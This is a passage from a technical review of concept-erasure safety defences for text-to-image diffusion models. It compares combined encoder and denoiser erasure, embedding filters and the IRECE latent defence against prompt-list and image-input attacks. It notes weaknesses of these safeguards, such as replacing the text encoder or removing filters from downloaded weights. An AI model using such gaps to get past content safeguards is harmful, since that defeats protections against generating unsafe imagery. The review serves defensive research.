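| Concept Ablation | 11.58% | 3.16% | 5.0% | 3.20% | 4.40% | 1.2% |
| EraseAnything | 29.47% | 3.16% | 12.6% | 6.60% | 2.50% | 2.5% |

On Ring-A-Bell, all three combinations did better than independent defences would, although only the gap for EraseAnything is large for a set of 95 prompts. On the 1,000 MMA prompts, the combinations with ESD and EraseAnything did about as well as independent defences would. Adding HiRM-R to Concept Ablation did not help there. The number of successful prompts rose from 32 to 44, though that increase could be due to chance.

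Combining Concept Ablation with HiRM-R could also backfire. Concept Ablation trains the denoiser to suppress the concept at the embeddings that the original encoder produces, but HiRM-R maps the same prompts to random new embeddings. The denoiser was not trained on those, so part of its protection may no longer apply.

Evaluations of the combined models have used only ready-made prompt lists, not attacks that use the models' gradients. The combination also loses its advantage when someone bypasses or replaces the text encoder, because only the edited denoiser remains. A provider that publishes its model weights should therefore judge a combination by the denoiser's robustness alone.

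Lee and colleagues paired a denoiser that had erased celebrities with an encoder that had erased nudity. This is a weaker combination than erasing the same concept from both, because each concept still had only one defence.

### Training both parts, or filtering between them

No published method appears to train the text encoder and the denoiser together against a single inner attack. *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) trains the denoiser jointly with a transformer that supplies the denoiser with a fused latent. The method applies ESD's loss to that latent, so the denoiser learns to suppress the concept for an altered image input as well as for the concept's name. However, the text embedding is a fixed input, so the method does not train the text encoder.

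Other researchers place a filter between the encoder and the denoiser, so that the image becomes $D(z,F(T(p)))$. *Safe Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) adds a module that scores each token for harmfulness and cleans the embedding. *Responsible Diffusion Models via Constraining Text Embeddings within Safe Regions* (2025) uses differences in the denoiser's noise predictions to find a direction in CLIP's embedding space, then applies it to each prompt's embedding. *Training-Free Safe Text Embedding Guidance for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) uses the partly formed image to correct the embedding during generation.

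Unlike a trained encoder, this kind of filter can check every embedding a hosted service receives, including those that users upload. But it doesn't change what the denoiser does with the embeddings that get through, and people who download the model can remove the filter.

For picture inputs, *M-ErasureBench* proposes a defence called IRECE that acts on the latent. At one denoising step, it uses cross-attention maps to find the region that matches the erased concept and replaces it with fresh noise. In the test with the erased model and an empty prompt, this lowered the detection rate from 92.9% to 35.1% for ESD, from 94.9% to 54.4% for UCE and from 94.4% to 42.2% for Receler. To use IRECE alongside encoder-only erasure, a service would probably have to keep a private copy of the original encoder, because the trained encoder's embedding of the concept's name no longer attends to the right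 region.

Several tests of the composition argument are missing. The recovery audit by Shi and colleagues covers six methods that edit the denoiser and none that edit only the encoder. Lee and colleagues did not run textual inversion on HiRM, and *M-ErasureBench*'s picture tests would be informative for AdvUnlearn, TEA and HiRM. Running textual inversion and the picture tests on an encoder-only model, a denoiser-only model and their combination would show how much protection the encoder adds once users can supply more than words. Repeating the comparison with an encoder and denoiser trained together would show whether training the denoiser on the new encoder's outputs fixes the mismatch that may have hurt Concept Ablation.
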